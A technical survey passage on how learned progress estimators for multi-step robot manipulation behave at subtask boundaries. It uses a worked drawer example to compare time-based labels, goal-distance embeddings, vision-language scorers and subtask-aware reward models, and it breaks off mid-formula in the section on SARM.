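# Learned progress estimates at subtask boundaries in multi-stage robot manipulation

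## What a progress estimate is and what can go wrong at a subtask boundary

A progress estimate is a learned score from 0 to 1 for how much of a task a robot has completed. A neural network computes the score from camera images, usually together with a written description of the task. Researchers build these estimators because the simplest feedback, a success-or-failure signal at the end of each attempt, does not measure progress during the attempt. Many household and factory tasks consist of several steps, called stages or subtasks. A subtask boundary, or hand-off, is the moment when one subtask is complete and the next begins. For example, a robot tidying a table reaches a subtask boundary when it has pulled a drawer open and turns to the object that belongs inside.

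### Inputs, outputs and uses

The simplest estimator uses only the current image. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is often not enough, because progress depends on what the robot has already done, which the current image may not show. Many estimators therefore use a window of recent frames or everything since the start, and some that score recordings afterwards use the whole video. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds the robot's joint positions to the images and outputs both the current subtask and a score.

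Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, tested how much a longer image history helps a model estimate progress on a parcel-handling task. They gave the model four sets of camera images and varied only how far back the images reached. Extending the span from 0.1 to 3 seconds cut the mean error from 0.0149 to 0.0114. Both errors are small, but the parcel task is short and has at most four subtasks.

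Estimators have three main uses, and two of them rest on the progress difference, the later score minus the earlier one:

d = P(t + Δ) − P(t)

Here P(t) is the score at time t and Δ is the length of the interval. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the network that turns camera images into motions) improves by repeating actions that earned reward, and the progress difference can serve as that reward. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards a short run of actions with the sum of the progress differences across it, weighting later differences slightly less.

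The second use is to weight demonstrations, the recordings of a person operating the robot. A policy that imitates every recorded action equally also learns the operator's fumbling. Chen and colleagues give an action zero weight if the score falls during it and full weight if the score rises by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, the weight depends on how the change in score compares with the running average.

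The third use is monitoring, which checks the score while the robot is still moving. *Reasoning on Call* (Cen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs the robot with a fast policy and calls a slower reasoning model when the score for the current subtask falls by 0.2, swings repeatedly across a range of more than 0.25, or stays within a band of 0.1 for 64 control steps. If the score went flat while the robot was working normally, the last condition would set off a false alarm.

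### The drawer example

Suppose a robot must open a drawer, put a block in and close the drawer. A clean demonstration takes 30 seconds, ten for each subtask. How should the progress estimate change over those 30 seconds?

Cao and colleagues give every subtask an equal share of the scale:

P = (k + p) / K

where K is the number of subtasks, k the number already complete, and p the local progress, meaning the share of the current subtask that is complete. The score then climbs to 1/3 as the drawer opens, to 2/3 as the block goes in and to 1 as the drawer closes. With steady work inside each subtask the ideal curve is a straight line, and nothing marks the boundaries on it. The table sets this curve beside three faulty ones, with numbers invented for illustration.

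| Time | State of the task | Ideal | Jump | Plateau | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | drawer shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 s | drawer open | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 11 s | gripper has left the handle | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 15 s | block on its way | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 s | block in drawer | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 21 s | gripper back on the handle | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
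| 30 s | drawer shut, block inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A jump is a sudden change in the score that is out of proportion to the change in the task. In the fourth column, the robot has only let go of the handle, yet the score rises by 0.27 in one second, eight times the proper amount. The differences across an episode always add up to the final score minus the first, so the excess at the jump leaves less for other steps. Here, the nine seconds of grasping and carrying that follow raise the score by 0.07 instead of 0.30.

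A plateau is a stretch in which the score stays flat although the task advances. The plateau in the fifth column ends in a jump as the score catches up. Scores are misordered when a less advanced state or execution scores higher than a more advanced one. In the last column, the drawer's front hides the block, so the scene resembles an open, empty drawer, and the score is lower at 20 seconds than at 10 seconds. Two executions can also be misordered, for instance if closing an empty drawer scores higher than leaving the drawer open with the block inside.

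Such shapes also occur on real robots. *RynnValue* (2026) compares its own model with Robometer, a widely used general-purpose estimator, on one real trajectory and describes "longer plateaus and abrupt jumps" in Robometer's curve after the robot recovers from a setback. The developers of the competing model chose this single example, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

Some irregularities in the estimate are harmless. Chen and colleagues give each subtask a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the demonstration time, so if placing the block usually took half the time, the boundaries would sit at 0.25 and 0.75. If every subtask had an equal share instead, the estimate would have to rise far more steeply during a three-second subtask than during a twenty-second one. A steep rise is a fault only if the estimate gets ahead of the robot's actual progress on the task.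 The estimate should also fall when the robot drops the block.

### Labels and error measures

An estimator learns from labels, and the cheapest label is elapsed time. For a successful recording of length T, the frame at time t gets

t / T

The remaining-time target counts down to completion instead:

−(T − t) / T

The second expression equals the first minus 1, so within one recording the two plot as the same line, shifted by 1. This no longer holds if they use different divisors. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining steps by the maximum episode length for the task. If that maximum is 60 seconds, a 30-second recording starts at −0.5 and a 60-second one at −1. These values preserve the difference in speed, which is lost when each recording is divided by its own length.

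Neither formula refers to subtasks. The progress difference of an elapsed-time label is Δ/T at every moment, so it cannot distinguish an action that helps from one that stalls or undoes earlier work, as *UR-VC* (2026) points out. The labels are also noisy. According to Chen and colleagues, the same fully flattened shirt can receive any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

To measure how far a score strays from a careful reference curve, researchers often use the root-mean-square error (RMSE): square the error at each frame, average the squares, take the root. Cao and colleagues multiply the result by K for long tasks:

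RMSE in subtask units = K × √(mean of (score − reference)²)

On this scale each subtask counts as 1, so an error of 0.5 is half a subtask. The conversion matters because an RMSE of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.3 of a subtask in the three-step drawer task but 0.9 of a subtask in a nine-step assembly.

However, RMSE averages over all frames, and boundaries are brief. If a score is perfect over 300 frames of the drawer task except for ten frames at a hand-off, where it is off by a whole subtask, its RMSE is 0.18 subtask units. A score that is off by a harmless 0.18 in every frame has the same RMSE.

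Other measures miss jumps for different reasons. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for estimators, uses a rank correlation to check whether later frames of a successful execution get higher estimates. Its stability measure has two factors: the net change in the estimate divided by its total movement up and down, and the share of time during which the estimate changes. Together these penalize wobbling and flat stretches. The flat ten seconds in the plateau column would cut the stability score to about 0.67. But the jump column gets the maximum score on both measures if the estimate rises slightly between the listed moments, because it then never falls or stops changing. Detecting the jump requires comparing the estimate with a reference curve.

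### Progress and value

A value function is trained to predict the future outcome from the current state, such as the chance of success or the time left. Its output often climbs toward completion, just as a progress estimate does. At a subtask boundary, however, a jump that would be an error in one can be correct in the other.

The middle subtask of the drawer task can be divided into grasping the block and carrying it, which makes a secure grasp a boundary. Suppose the grasp succeeds half the time, a miss ends the attempt, and everything after a secure grasp always works. The value function, here the chance of success, should be 0.5 as the gripper closes. It should then jump to 1 if the grasp held or 0 if it missed, because the grasp was the only uncertainty in the task. The two possible changes, +0.5 and −0.5, average to zero, as they should for a well-calibrated forecast, because if it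 were going to rise on average, it should have been higher already. Progress, however, advances by perhaps a hundredth, because closing the fingers is a small part of the work.

When a task has several uncertain steps, the jumps in value multiply together. *DuoBench* (Jülg, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, reports how many of the attempts that reach each stage also pass it. The overall success rate is the product of these pass rates, so passing a stage divides the chance of success by that stage's rate. In a task with a hinged chest, a policy called ACT had a pass rate of 39% at its hardest stage, so passing that stage multiplies its chance of success by about 2.6. A second policy, π0.5, had its lowest pass rate at a different stage, where the rate was 56% and the factor is about 1.8. The correct value curve therefore depends on which policy is running, although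 the correct progress curve is the same for both.

Time left behaves similarly. If each attempt at a grasp takes five seconds and half of them fail, the robot needs ten seconds of grasping on average. At the end of an attempt, before the result is known, the expected time left is five seconds. It then drops to zero if the grasp succeeded or rises to ten seconds if it failed. The trained model's prediction jumps because the model averages over recordings that it cannot yet tell apart. The remaining-time target for a single recording has no such jump and rises evenly from start to finish.

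Many authors use "value" and "progress" interchangeably. *ROVER* (2025) defines its value function as normalized task progress, and Wang and colleagues likewise use "value" for progress derived from annotations. *Motus2* (2026) does the reverse, plotting "predicted task progress" from a model whose outputs range from −1 to 1. These outputs are used to rank attempts against one another and are not calibrated probabilities of success. In one tea-making episode, the score rises to 0.14 once the water is in the cup, then falls to −0.47 while the robot fails to lift a lid. The fall is sensible as a forecast of trouble but would be wrong as a measure of work done, since the water is still in the cup.

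Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods by what each output represents, and they separate "absolute progress" from "temporal value" for this reason. We need to know which of the two a curve shows before we can judge it. In simulation, the future value that *PhysVAM* (2026) predicts rises by 0.441 around a successful lift and falls by 0.184 around a missed grasp. Changes of that size could well be right for a chance of success, and one would check them against how often such grasps lead to success. But if the curve showed the share of work completed, 0.441 would be a large increase for one lift.

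### Why boundaries are hard

The goal changes at a subtask boundary, so a movement that was a setback before the boundary can be progress after it. For example, moving the gripper away from the handle interrupts the work while the drawer is still opening, but starts the next subtask once the drawer is open. Liang and colleagues describe how different progress scores respond to such a withdrawal. A score based on visual distance to the goal can fall, and one trained on elapsed time can rise whether or not the withdrawal serves the task. A score based on a written procedure can rise correctly if the procedure includes that step.

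The scene, by contrast, may barely change. A drawer that is 98% open looks much like one that is fully open, although the current subtask is different. Worse, a half-open drawer with a gripper on the handle scores 1/6 if the robot is opening it and 5/6 if the robot is closing it. If the block is out of view, the model needs history to distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues point out that a network trained to minimize squared error outputs the average of the possibilities when it cannot tell which is correct. Here that average is 0.5, the score for a block halfway to the drawer, which fits neither case.

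Contact often completes a subtask, but the gripper tends to hide it. Fingers closed around a small block can look the same as fingers closed beside it until the arm lifts. An estimator that scores recordings afterwards can use the later frames, where the block either rises or stays behind, but a monitor running alongside the robot has to wait for them. In the closest systematic test, Liang and colleagues showed 27 estimators the same executions with and without the camera view needed to judge them, and none signalled when that view was missing. The test did not isolate fingers covering an object, but it suggests that estimators will usually give a confident estimate when contact is hidden.

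Training data are also scarce near subtask boundaries, where they matter most. In the 30-second drawer task, only 2 seconds, or about 7% of the frames, fall within half a second of one of the two boundaries. To compensate, Cen and colleagues halve the interval between training samples around annotated boundaries, so their model trains on twice as many frames from just before and just after each one.

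More samples help only as far as the labels are right, and people may not agree on the frame in which a drawer becomes open. When Liu and colleagues test whether models can name the current subtask, they sample away from the boundaries to reduce this ambiguity. That is reasonable for a test of recognition, but a model could do well on it and still place every subtask boundary a second late.

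## How estimators without subtasks produce jumps and plateaus

A whole-task estimator outputs one score for the entire task without identifying the current subtask. Some of these estimators learn to predict elapsed time, some measure how far the scene is from a goal, and others query a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text. On a single-step task, such as picking up a cup, all three approaches can produce a smoothly rising curve. On longer tasks they fail for different reasons, although elapsed time is a factor in most of them.

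### Elapsed time

An elapsed-time label assumes that the robot reaches the same state at the same fraction of every recording. *SARM* (Chen et al.) explains that shirt folding violates this assumption because the number of motions needed to flatten a shirt depends on where it lies and how the fabric is bunched. Labels for the same flattened shirt therefore range from 0.2 to 0.8. If they were spread evenly over that range, the best single prediction would be 0.5, and it would typically miss by 0.17.

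To see how such labels affect training, suppose there are two demonstrations of the drawer task. In A, opening the drawer takes 10 seconds, placing the block takes 20 and closing the drawer takes 10. In B, the drawer is stiff and takes 30 seconds to open, but the other two subtasks take as long as in A.

| State | Label in A (40 s) | Label in B (60 s) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer shut, block outside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
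| drawer open | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.016 |
| block in drawer | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| drawer shut, block inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the network outputs c for the open drawer, its mean squared error over the two demonstrations is

½[(c − 0.25)² + (c − 0.50)²] = (c − 0.375)² + 0.0156

The first term disappears when the network outputs the mean, 0.375. The second term is the variance of the labels, and more training cannot remove it as long as the two open drawers look the same. More demonstrations do not help either if the opening times keep varying. The square root of this variance is 0.125, more than a third of a subtask in this three-step task.

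The mean can also produce a false drop at the boundary. Demonstration B spends three times as long opening the drawer, so it supplies three times as many frames of a drawer that is almost open. The best prediction just before the boundary is therefore closer to B's label, at (0.25 + 3 × 0.50) / 4 = 0.44. Both demonstrations spend 20 seconds placing the block, so they count equally just after the boundary, where the best prediction is 0.375. A network that fitted these labels as well as possible would lower its score by 0.06 when the robot finished opening the drawer.

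Averaging flattens the curve wherever successive frames look alike. Suppose that from second 12 to second 20 of demonstration A, the gripper works its fingers around the block while the camera shows only the back of the hand. The labels rise from 0.3 to 0.5, but a network that cannot distinguish the frames outputs the average, 0.4, for all of them. The score jumps by 0.1 when the stretch begins, stays flat, and jumps by 0.1 again when the block comes into view. In general, a stretch of indistinguishable frames that takes up a share s of the recording produces a plateau with a jump of s/2 at each end. Hand-offs between subtasks are prone to this because the gripper often hides the contact that completes a subtask.

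With a longer image history, the network could infer how long the drawer took to open and fit both labels exactly, with 0.25 after ten seconds and 0.5 after thirty. But it would then give a higher score to the robot that opened the drawer more slowly. To keep the network from inferring elapsed time from the frame numbers, Chen and colleagues mark the position of the first frame only, as an earlier estimator called ReWiND does.

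### Remaining time

Predicting the time left avoids part of the problem. The value function of π0.6* predicts the remaining time as a negative fraction of a fixed maximum for the task. If that maximum is 60 seconds, the open drawer gets −0.5 in both demonstrations, however long it took to open, because 30 seconds remain in each. The labels now conflict at the start of the task instead, where the two scenes look the same but the label is −0.67 in A and −1 in B.

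Remaining-time labels therefore conflict before a subtask of variable duration and agree after it. Suppose instead that opening and closing always take 10 seconds each, while placing the block takes 10 seconds in one demonstration and 30 in another. The open drawer is then labeled −0.33 or −0.67, and the network outputs −0.5. In the quicker demonstration, the score must rise from −0.5 to −0.17 while the robot places the block, twice the rise in that demonstration's own labels. The −0.5 is a reasonable forecast, since nothing in the image shows how long the placing will take, but as a measure of work done, the score rises too fast when a subtask is executed quickly and too slowly when it is executed slowly. If the durations of several later subtasks vary independently, their variances add up, so the conflict is largest at the start of a long task and shrinks at each subtask boundary.

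*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows π0.6* in predicting remaining time but divides by each recording's own length, and reports that this makes fine-tuning easier on rollouts of varying duration. The open drawer then gets −0.75 in A and −0.5 in B. These are the elapsed-time labels minus 1, so the variance is again the full 0.016. The network also receives a prediction of the current type of action, such as pulling or pouring, which a whole-task estimator lacks.

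### Distance to a goal

Another approach needs no progress labels. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, and the estimator measures how far the present scene is from it. Comparing pixels directly would be too sensitive to lighting and camera position, so a network φ first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes what the image shows. With o for the current image and g for the goal image, the score is

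V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

and the reward for a step is the amount by which the distance shrinks.

Whether this works depends on how φ is trained. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, which trains φ on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. VIP treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and gives every earlier frame a reward of −1. The training loss pulls the first and last frames of the clip together in the embedding. It also links neighbouring frames' distances to the goal, so that each frame ends up about one step farther away than the next. The distance approximates a discounted count of the frames left until the goal, so VIP also learns from elapsed time, although it has no explicit time labels.

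Within a single subtask, the distance to the goal shrinks fairly steadily. Ma and colleagues counted "bumps", steps at which this distance grows, and found far fewer for VIP than for other embeddings on both human and robot videos. In a simulated kitchen, where each test involved one action on one object, a planner using VIP's reward succeeded up to 44% of the time when it could try more candidate motions. With the other embeddings, more candidates often made the planner perform worse, because it found motions that raised the score without advancing the task.

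The same work includes two real multi-step tasks, folding a towel and picking and placing a toy melon. The researchers recorded about 20 demonstrations of each and used VIP's reward to weight the recorded actions. Success rose from 20% to 90% on the towel and from 10% to 60% on the melon, over ten attempts per method. These results are encouraging, but weighting demonstrations is an easier use of the score than guiding a robot from one subtask into the next, because the operator had already carried out the steps in the right order.

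The drawer task is much harder for goal distance. The drawer is shut in both the first image and the goal image, with a small block on the table in the first and out of sight in the second. Opening the drawer therefore makes the scene look less like the goal. As the distance grows, the progress score could fall throughout the first subtask, then change little while the robot fetches the block, and rise only as the drawer closes in the last subtask. Chen and colleagues argue more generally in *SARM* that a single goal distance does not capture intermediate progress, so it often becomes uninformative or misleading when a task has several subtasks.

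With a written goal, the user doesn't have to photograph the finished task. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) extended VIP so that images and sentences share one embedding, which lets the estimator measure the distance from a frame to a description. They started from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and trained it on 90,000 annotated clips of people working in kitchens. The text part of the loss matches each description only with the last frame of its clip, so the network isn't directly trained on how well intermediate frames fit the description. The resulting progress curves are less smooth for text goals than for image goals.

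When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model on robot demonstrations by matching only final frames with text, it represented the last frame and the sentence almost identically, but the scores in between became uneven. With the full loss, which also trains on the intermediate frames, the average curve was nearly straight. Each of these kitchen demonstrations covered a single action, so the comparison explains uneven scores within a subtask but not what happens across several.

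In one of their videos, a robot putting a hat on a bottle lifts the hat higher than it needs to, and the estimated distance to the goal briefly rises. The resulting fall in the score is justified because the extra height is unnecessary. But an estimator that reacts to the lift because the hat moves away from the bottle could also react to a necessary detour, such as raising a block over the front of a drawer.

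### Finding subtask boundaries in the distance curve

*Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a weakness of goal distance to find subtasks. Embeddings such as VIP are trained on short clips of single actions, over which the distance to the last frame falls steadily. In a long recording, early frames belong to other subtasks, and the embedding has never learned whether they bring the final goal closer. The distance therefore plateaus near the boundaries between subtasks instead of falling steadily.

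The method works backward from the end. It takes the last frame as the goal o_t and looks for the latest earlier frame o_h at which

d(o_h; o_t) < d(o_{h+1}; o_t)

where d is the embedding distance. This is the point at which going further back in time no longer increases the distance. The frame o_h becomes a new goal, and the search repeats from there until it reaches the start of the recording. In the drawer task, the first search would run back through the closing of the drawer, with the distance growing as the drawer slides open. If the distance stops growing at the moment the robot releases the block, that frame becomes a subgoal showing an open drawer with the block inside. Real curves are noisy, so Zhang and colleagues smooth them first and set a minimum interval between subgoals.

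They then tested whether these subgoals make a better reward than the final frame. A simulated robot had to open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch and slide a cabinet door, learning by trial and error from one video without action labels. When the reward was based on distance to the final frame, the robot never completed the task, and its best run finished only one of the four subtasks. When the reward was based on distance to the next subgoal, it succeeded 65% of the time on average over three training runs, and 100% of the time in the best run. With a second embedding, R3M, the robot again never succeeded using the final frame and succeeded 65% of the time using subgoals.

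This is direct evidence that the distance to a final image can be useless early in a long task, since only the goal changed, not the embedding or the learning algorithm. The evidence comes from one sequence of actions in one simulator. The new reward also avoids jumps caused by switching subgoals, because each step compares two distances to the same subgoal.

Results for imitation learning were more mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on recordings in which people handled four of seven kitchen objects in varying orders. Adding subgoals to a policy built on VIP left the success rate at about 74% for orders seen in training. For unseen orders, it raised the success rate from 3.5% to 18.8% and the share of subtasks completed from 24% to 57%. Frames picked at random made worse subgoals, which suggests that the method finds meaningful points in the recording. Success rates do not measure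 how close those points are to the true subtask boundaries.

### Prompted vision-language models

A vision-language model can recognize drawers and shirts, so it might judge progress without training on robots. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. They gave it 30 frames from a recording and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in their original order, the answers tended to form a steadily rising line for every video. Failed attempts got much the same line, so it carried little information about the task, even though it looks ideal on a clean demonstration, with no jump or plateau at any boundary.

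Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles the frames so that the model can't produce a good curve just by raising the score with each frame. The model receives the true first frame as an anchor, then scores the others one after another, with its earlier scores as context. Scoring each frame in isolation does not work either. On one large robot dataset, the rank correlation between score and true frame order was −0.08 for isolated frames and 0.74 for GVL.

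However, shuffling removes information that can matter at subtask boundaries, where the order of the frames is sometimes the only way to tell two similar scenes apart, such as a half-open drawer during opening and during closing. Without it, the model has little basis for scoring the two frames differently. GVL also needs the complete recording, so in this form it cannot monitor a robot that is still moving.

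Results are much weaker on longer tasks than on short ones. Ma and colleagues collected 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, including folding a dress and removing three gears in sequence. Across 500 demonstrations, the median rank correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one other demonstration of the same task with the correct progress values. Those values are elapsed-time labels, so the example also shows the model its operator's pace.

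The average rank correlation was only 0.09 for opening a drawer and 0.19 for removing the gears. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overhead camera, which did not show enough detail to distinguish the stages. On both tasks, policies trained on demonstrations weighted by these scores did worse than unweighted ones, with 4 successes in ten attempts against 6 for the drawer and 4.67 against 7 for the gears. The low correlations show that the model often could not put the stages of a task in order, but not whether its scores jumped, stalled or fluctuated.

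Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, argue that models like these understand more of the video than their written percentages suggest. Their method never asks for a number. It shows the model the video up to time t, states that the robot completes the given task, and reads off the probability that the model's next word would be "True":

r_t = log P("True" | video up to t, task description)

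The logarithm greatly changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the probability is 0.001 at the start, 0.01 once the drawer is open and 0.9 at the end. If the raw probabilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the open drawer is at 0.01, and the curve stays almost flat until the end. On a rescaled logarithmic scale, the open drawer is at 0.34, close to the ideal third. But completing a subtask is not guaranteed to multiply the probability by the right factor, because the question concerns the whole task and "True" is the wrong answer at every boundary except the last.

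Chen and colleagues observe that their example curves plateau when the robot completes an intermediate subtask and rise faster while it is handling objects. They see this as a strength of the method, a sign that the score follows the structure of the task. That interpretation is fair if the robot pauses between subtasks, but if it is already reaching for the next object, the score misses real progress, although perhaps only a little.

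They also compared the scores with reference curves built from annotated subtask boundaries, on 497 successful recordings of 113 real tasks. An open model with 8 billion parameters had a mean absolute error of 0.126, which would be about 0.38 of a subtask in a three-step task. A version with 32 billion parameters did worse, at 0.194, so a larger model does not necessarily place the steps more accurately.

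Those errors apply to curves that the researchers rescaled by setting the lowest value in each recording to 0 and the highest to 1. A single very low value at the start can then squeeze all later subtasks into the top of the scale. Rescaling also requires the whole recording, and it would give the best moment of a failed attempt a score of 1. Chen and colleagues therefore use the rescaled curve only for evaluation and plotting. A robot that needs a score while it works would have to use the raw logarithm, which has no fixed value for "one third done".

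### Fine-tuned vision-language models

Fine-tuning on robot recordings gives the model a fixed scale but requires labels. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. For successful demonstrations, the target at each frame is again t/T. Failed attempts have no reliable progress labels, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two recordings does the task better. It also trains on successful videos with part of the action played backward, where the targets fall as the work is undone.

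Robometer divides the scale into ten bins and predicts a probability for each one, so in principle it can represent conflicting labels. For the open drawer in the two demonstrations above, the model could put half its probability near 0.25 and half near 0.5. But the reported score is the average over the bins, which is again 0.375, so the ambiguity would be visible only in the bin probabilities.

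The comparisons between recordings teach the model that a successful attempt is better than a failed one, and that behaviour suited to another instruction counts as no progress. They don't determine what progress value an open drawer should have within a successful attempt. Liang and colleagues also reduce every training clip to eight frames so that the model cannot use length as a sign of quality. Eight frames spread evenly over the first 50 seconds of a task are about seven seconds apart, so a brief grasp or release can fall between two of them.

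Their main results are a 14% average gain in rank correlation over earlier estimators and a 32% relative gain in distinguishing successful attempts from poor ones. Both results measure how well an estimator orders frames or whole attempts, so an estimator could improve on both while its estimates still jumped at every subtask boundary. In *SARM2*, Chen and colleagues compared Robometer and TOPReward with their own model on ten of their own tasks, and found that both tended to overestimate progress. Because the comparison involved their own model, they were not neutral evaluators.

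RoboReward, another fine-tuned model, has a coarser scale. According to Liang and colleagues, it predicts progress on a scale from 1 to 5, using labels that commercial vision-language models helped produce by pairing recordings with altered instructions. The coarse scale creates jumps and plateaus even when every label is correct. Suppose the five levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and the model always picks the nearest one. During a 30-second drawer task with steady progress, the score then jumps by 0.25 at about 4, 11, 19 and 26 seconds and stays flat for 7.5 seconds between jumps, while the subtask boundaries are at 10 and 20 seconds. In a nine-step assembly, each of the three middle levels spans more than two subtasks, so the robot could complete an entire subtask without the score changing.

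## Estimators that identify the subtask first

A subtask-aware estimator uses a subtask selector to identify the current subtask before it computes the score. A half-open drawer can then get a low score while the robot is opening it and a high one while the robot is closing it, even if the two images look the same. The earliest design covered here relied on a simulator to identify the subtask. Later designs compared video with written descriptions, and the most recent use classifiers trained on labeled video.

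### Simulator tests for each stage

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) presents a reward for reinforcement learning in simulation, where a program can tell which stage the robot has reached by running yes-or-no tests on the simulator's state. For opening a cabinet door, one test checks whether both fingers are pressing on the handle, and another checks whether the door has passed 90% of its range. Passing a later test also counts as passing the earlier ones, so the robot can let go of an open door without falling back to the grasping stage.

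For each stage, Mu and colleagues train a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell attempts that got beyond the stage from attempts that did not. Its main inputs are the robot's joint angles and velocities and the goal. The reward is

R = k + α × tanh(D_k)

where k is the stage, counted from 0, D_k is the discriminator's output, and tanh squeezes that output into the range from −1 to 1. With α = 1/3, the reward in stage 0 stays below 1/3, and the reward in stage 1 stays above 2/3. Crossing a boundary therefore raises the reward by more than 1 − 2α = 1/3. In the drawer task, with success counted as 3, this is more than 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten control steps per second, the ideal straight line would rise by 0.003 in the same step.

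The resulting curve, which Mu and colleagues describe as smooth, is smoother than the bare stage number, but the formula guarantees a jump at every boundary. The jump is deliberate. DrS rewards the robot for being in a state, whereas a progress difference rewards the change between two states, so the DrS reward has to be higher at every step of a later stage than at the end of an earlier one. When Mu and colleagues dropped k and added up the outputs of all the discriminators, robots learned much less well. The reward rises in states that are more typical of attempts that got further. It isn't meant to measure how much of a stage is complete, so its value at the midpoint of a stage can be almost anywhere in that stage's range.

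The exact position of a boundary mattered little in their pick-and-place experiments. Relaxing the test for "object at the goal" from 2.5 to 5 or 10 centimetres barely changed how efficiently robots learned. But when all the stages were merged into one, the learned reward could not train robots on new objects.

### Matching images to descriptions

*VICtoR* (Hung, Lo and colleagues, 2024) is a reward model that works from images and a written instruction. A stage detector finds the robot's place in the task, and a second component measures progress within the current motion. According to Chen and colleagues in *SARM*, VICtoR identifies the motion and its progress by comparing an embedding of the current frame with an embedding of the text. Hung and colleagues train it only on demonstrations of primitive motions and report a 43% improvement in success on long tasks over the best earlier methods.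 Training on single motions avoids the need to collect long demonstrations, but these recordings presumably contain few transitions between motions. A continuous score at a boundary would then depend on both components placing the end of a motion at the same point.

Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, introduced REDS, which also replaces the simulator tests with images. The need for this became clear when they tried DrS on a real furniture-assembly task, because a person had to identify the subtasks by hand. REDS requires annotated subtasks only for its training demonstrations. When it scores a robot, it receives the last few camera images and one written instruction per subtask. A network turns the images into a vector v and each instruction i into a vector e_i, and the selector picks the subtask with the highest value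 of

sim(v, e_i) + η × (K − i)

where sim is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A further small network computes the score from v and the chosen e_i.

The term with η favours earlier subtasks, to stop the selector from moving on too soon. For furniture assembly, η is 0.05. With that value, the bonus in the drawer task would be 0.10 for opening, 0.05 for placing and 0 for closing. If the images had a similarity of 0.60 to "open the drawer" and 0.64 to "put the block in", the selector would stay with opening, because the totals would be 0.70 for opening and 0.69 for placing. The bonus can also delay the selector's recognition of a real switch to the next subtask.

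The selector also labels failed attempts, which Kim and colleagues add to the training data. If the similarity falls below a threshold, REDS marks the subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the recording to that subtask, even if the robot recovers. The threshold is the 75th percentile of the similarities in expert demonstrations, which is strict because three quarters of the expert frames fall below it. Kim and colleagues corrected some of the labels for the furniture task by hand.

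### Are REDS scores step-shaped?

Chen and colleagues object that the REDS score is shaped like a staircase, with only a mild rise inside each subtask, and that it generalizes poorly when recordings proceed at different speeds. The loss function in Kim and colleagues supports the first objection. Its reference is the subtask index itself, which is 1 for every frame of opening the drawer, 2 for placing the block and 3 for closing. Training minimizes the distance

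D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the index over a set of frames. D is zero only if the score has one flat level per subtask, with equal steps between levels. A straight line over K equal subtasks has a correlation of √(1 − 1/K²) with the index. In the three-step drawer task, the ideal progress curve would therefore have a distance of 0.17, and a staircase would have a distance of 0.

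Another term in the loss discourages flat levels. It adds a penalty unless the later of two demonstration frames, taken a short interval apart, scores at least 0.05 higher than the earlier one. But correlation does not depend on scale, so the network can keep both terms low by making the steps taller. If each step is 5 high, a rise of 0.05 is only 1% of a step. Together, the two terms favour a staircase whose levels slope upward.

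That fits the example curves in Kim and colleagues, who describe clear changes at the transitions and "progressive reward signals throughout each subtask". Robots learned significantly less well when the researchers removed the term that produces the slope within each subtask. On unseen furniture recordings, REDS had a distance of 0.07 from the annotated steps, while the other methods had distances of at least 0.60. A step-shaped curve would have a low distance, but so would a straight line, whose distance over seven equal subtasks would also be 0.07. "Step-shaped" fairly describes the training target, and also the output, as long as it does not mean flat between the steps.

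The objection about speed is weaker. The subtask index is the same however long a subtask takes, so speed affects the labels only through the required rise of 0.05 per interval. A 30-second opening contains three times as many intervals as a 10-second one, so it requires three times the rise for the same movement. Chen and colleagues tested REDS against a reference that rises evenly within each subtask. Any estimate that rises in steps would differ from this reference, so the test does not separate the effect of speed from the effect of the steps.

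They also doubt that text similarity can separate subtasks with similar descriptions. Kim and colleagues largely agree, warning that subtasks with similar images and instructions can get inappropriate rewards. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" would be a difficult pair. Kim and colleagues also report that REDS struggled to detect subtle changes, such as a furniture leg being screwed in.

### Fixed shares of the scale

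SARM replaces the staircase with a continuous curve built from annotated subtask boundaries. For T-shirt folding, Chen and colleagues wrote a five-subtask protocol for 500 demonstrations and an eight-subtask protocol for another 200. Annotators watched the overhead video and recorded the first and last frame of each subtask. The researchers excluded demonstrations with a missing subtask or serious mistakes.

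Each subtask's share of the scale is its average share of the demonstration time. With P(k) for the sum of the first k shares, the label for a frame in subtask k is

y = P(k − 1) + share(k) × τ

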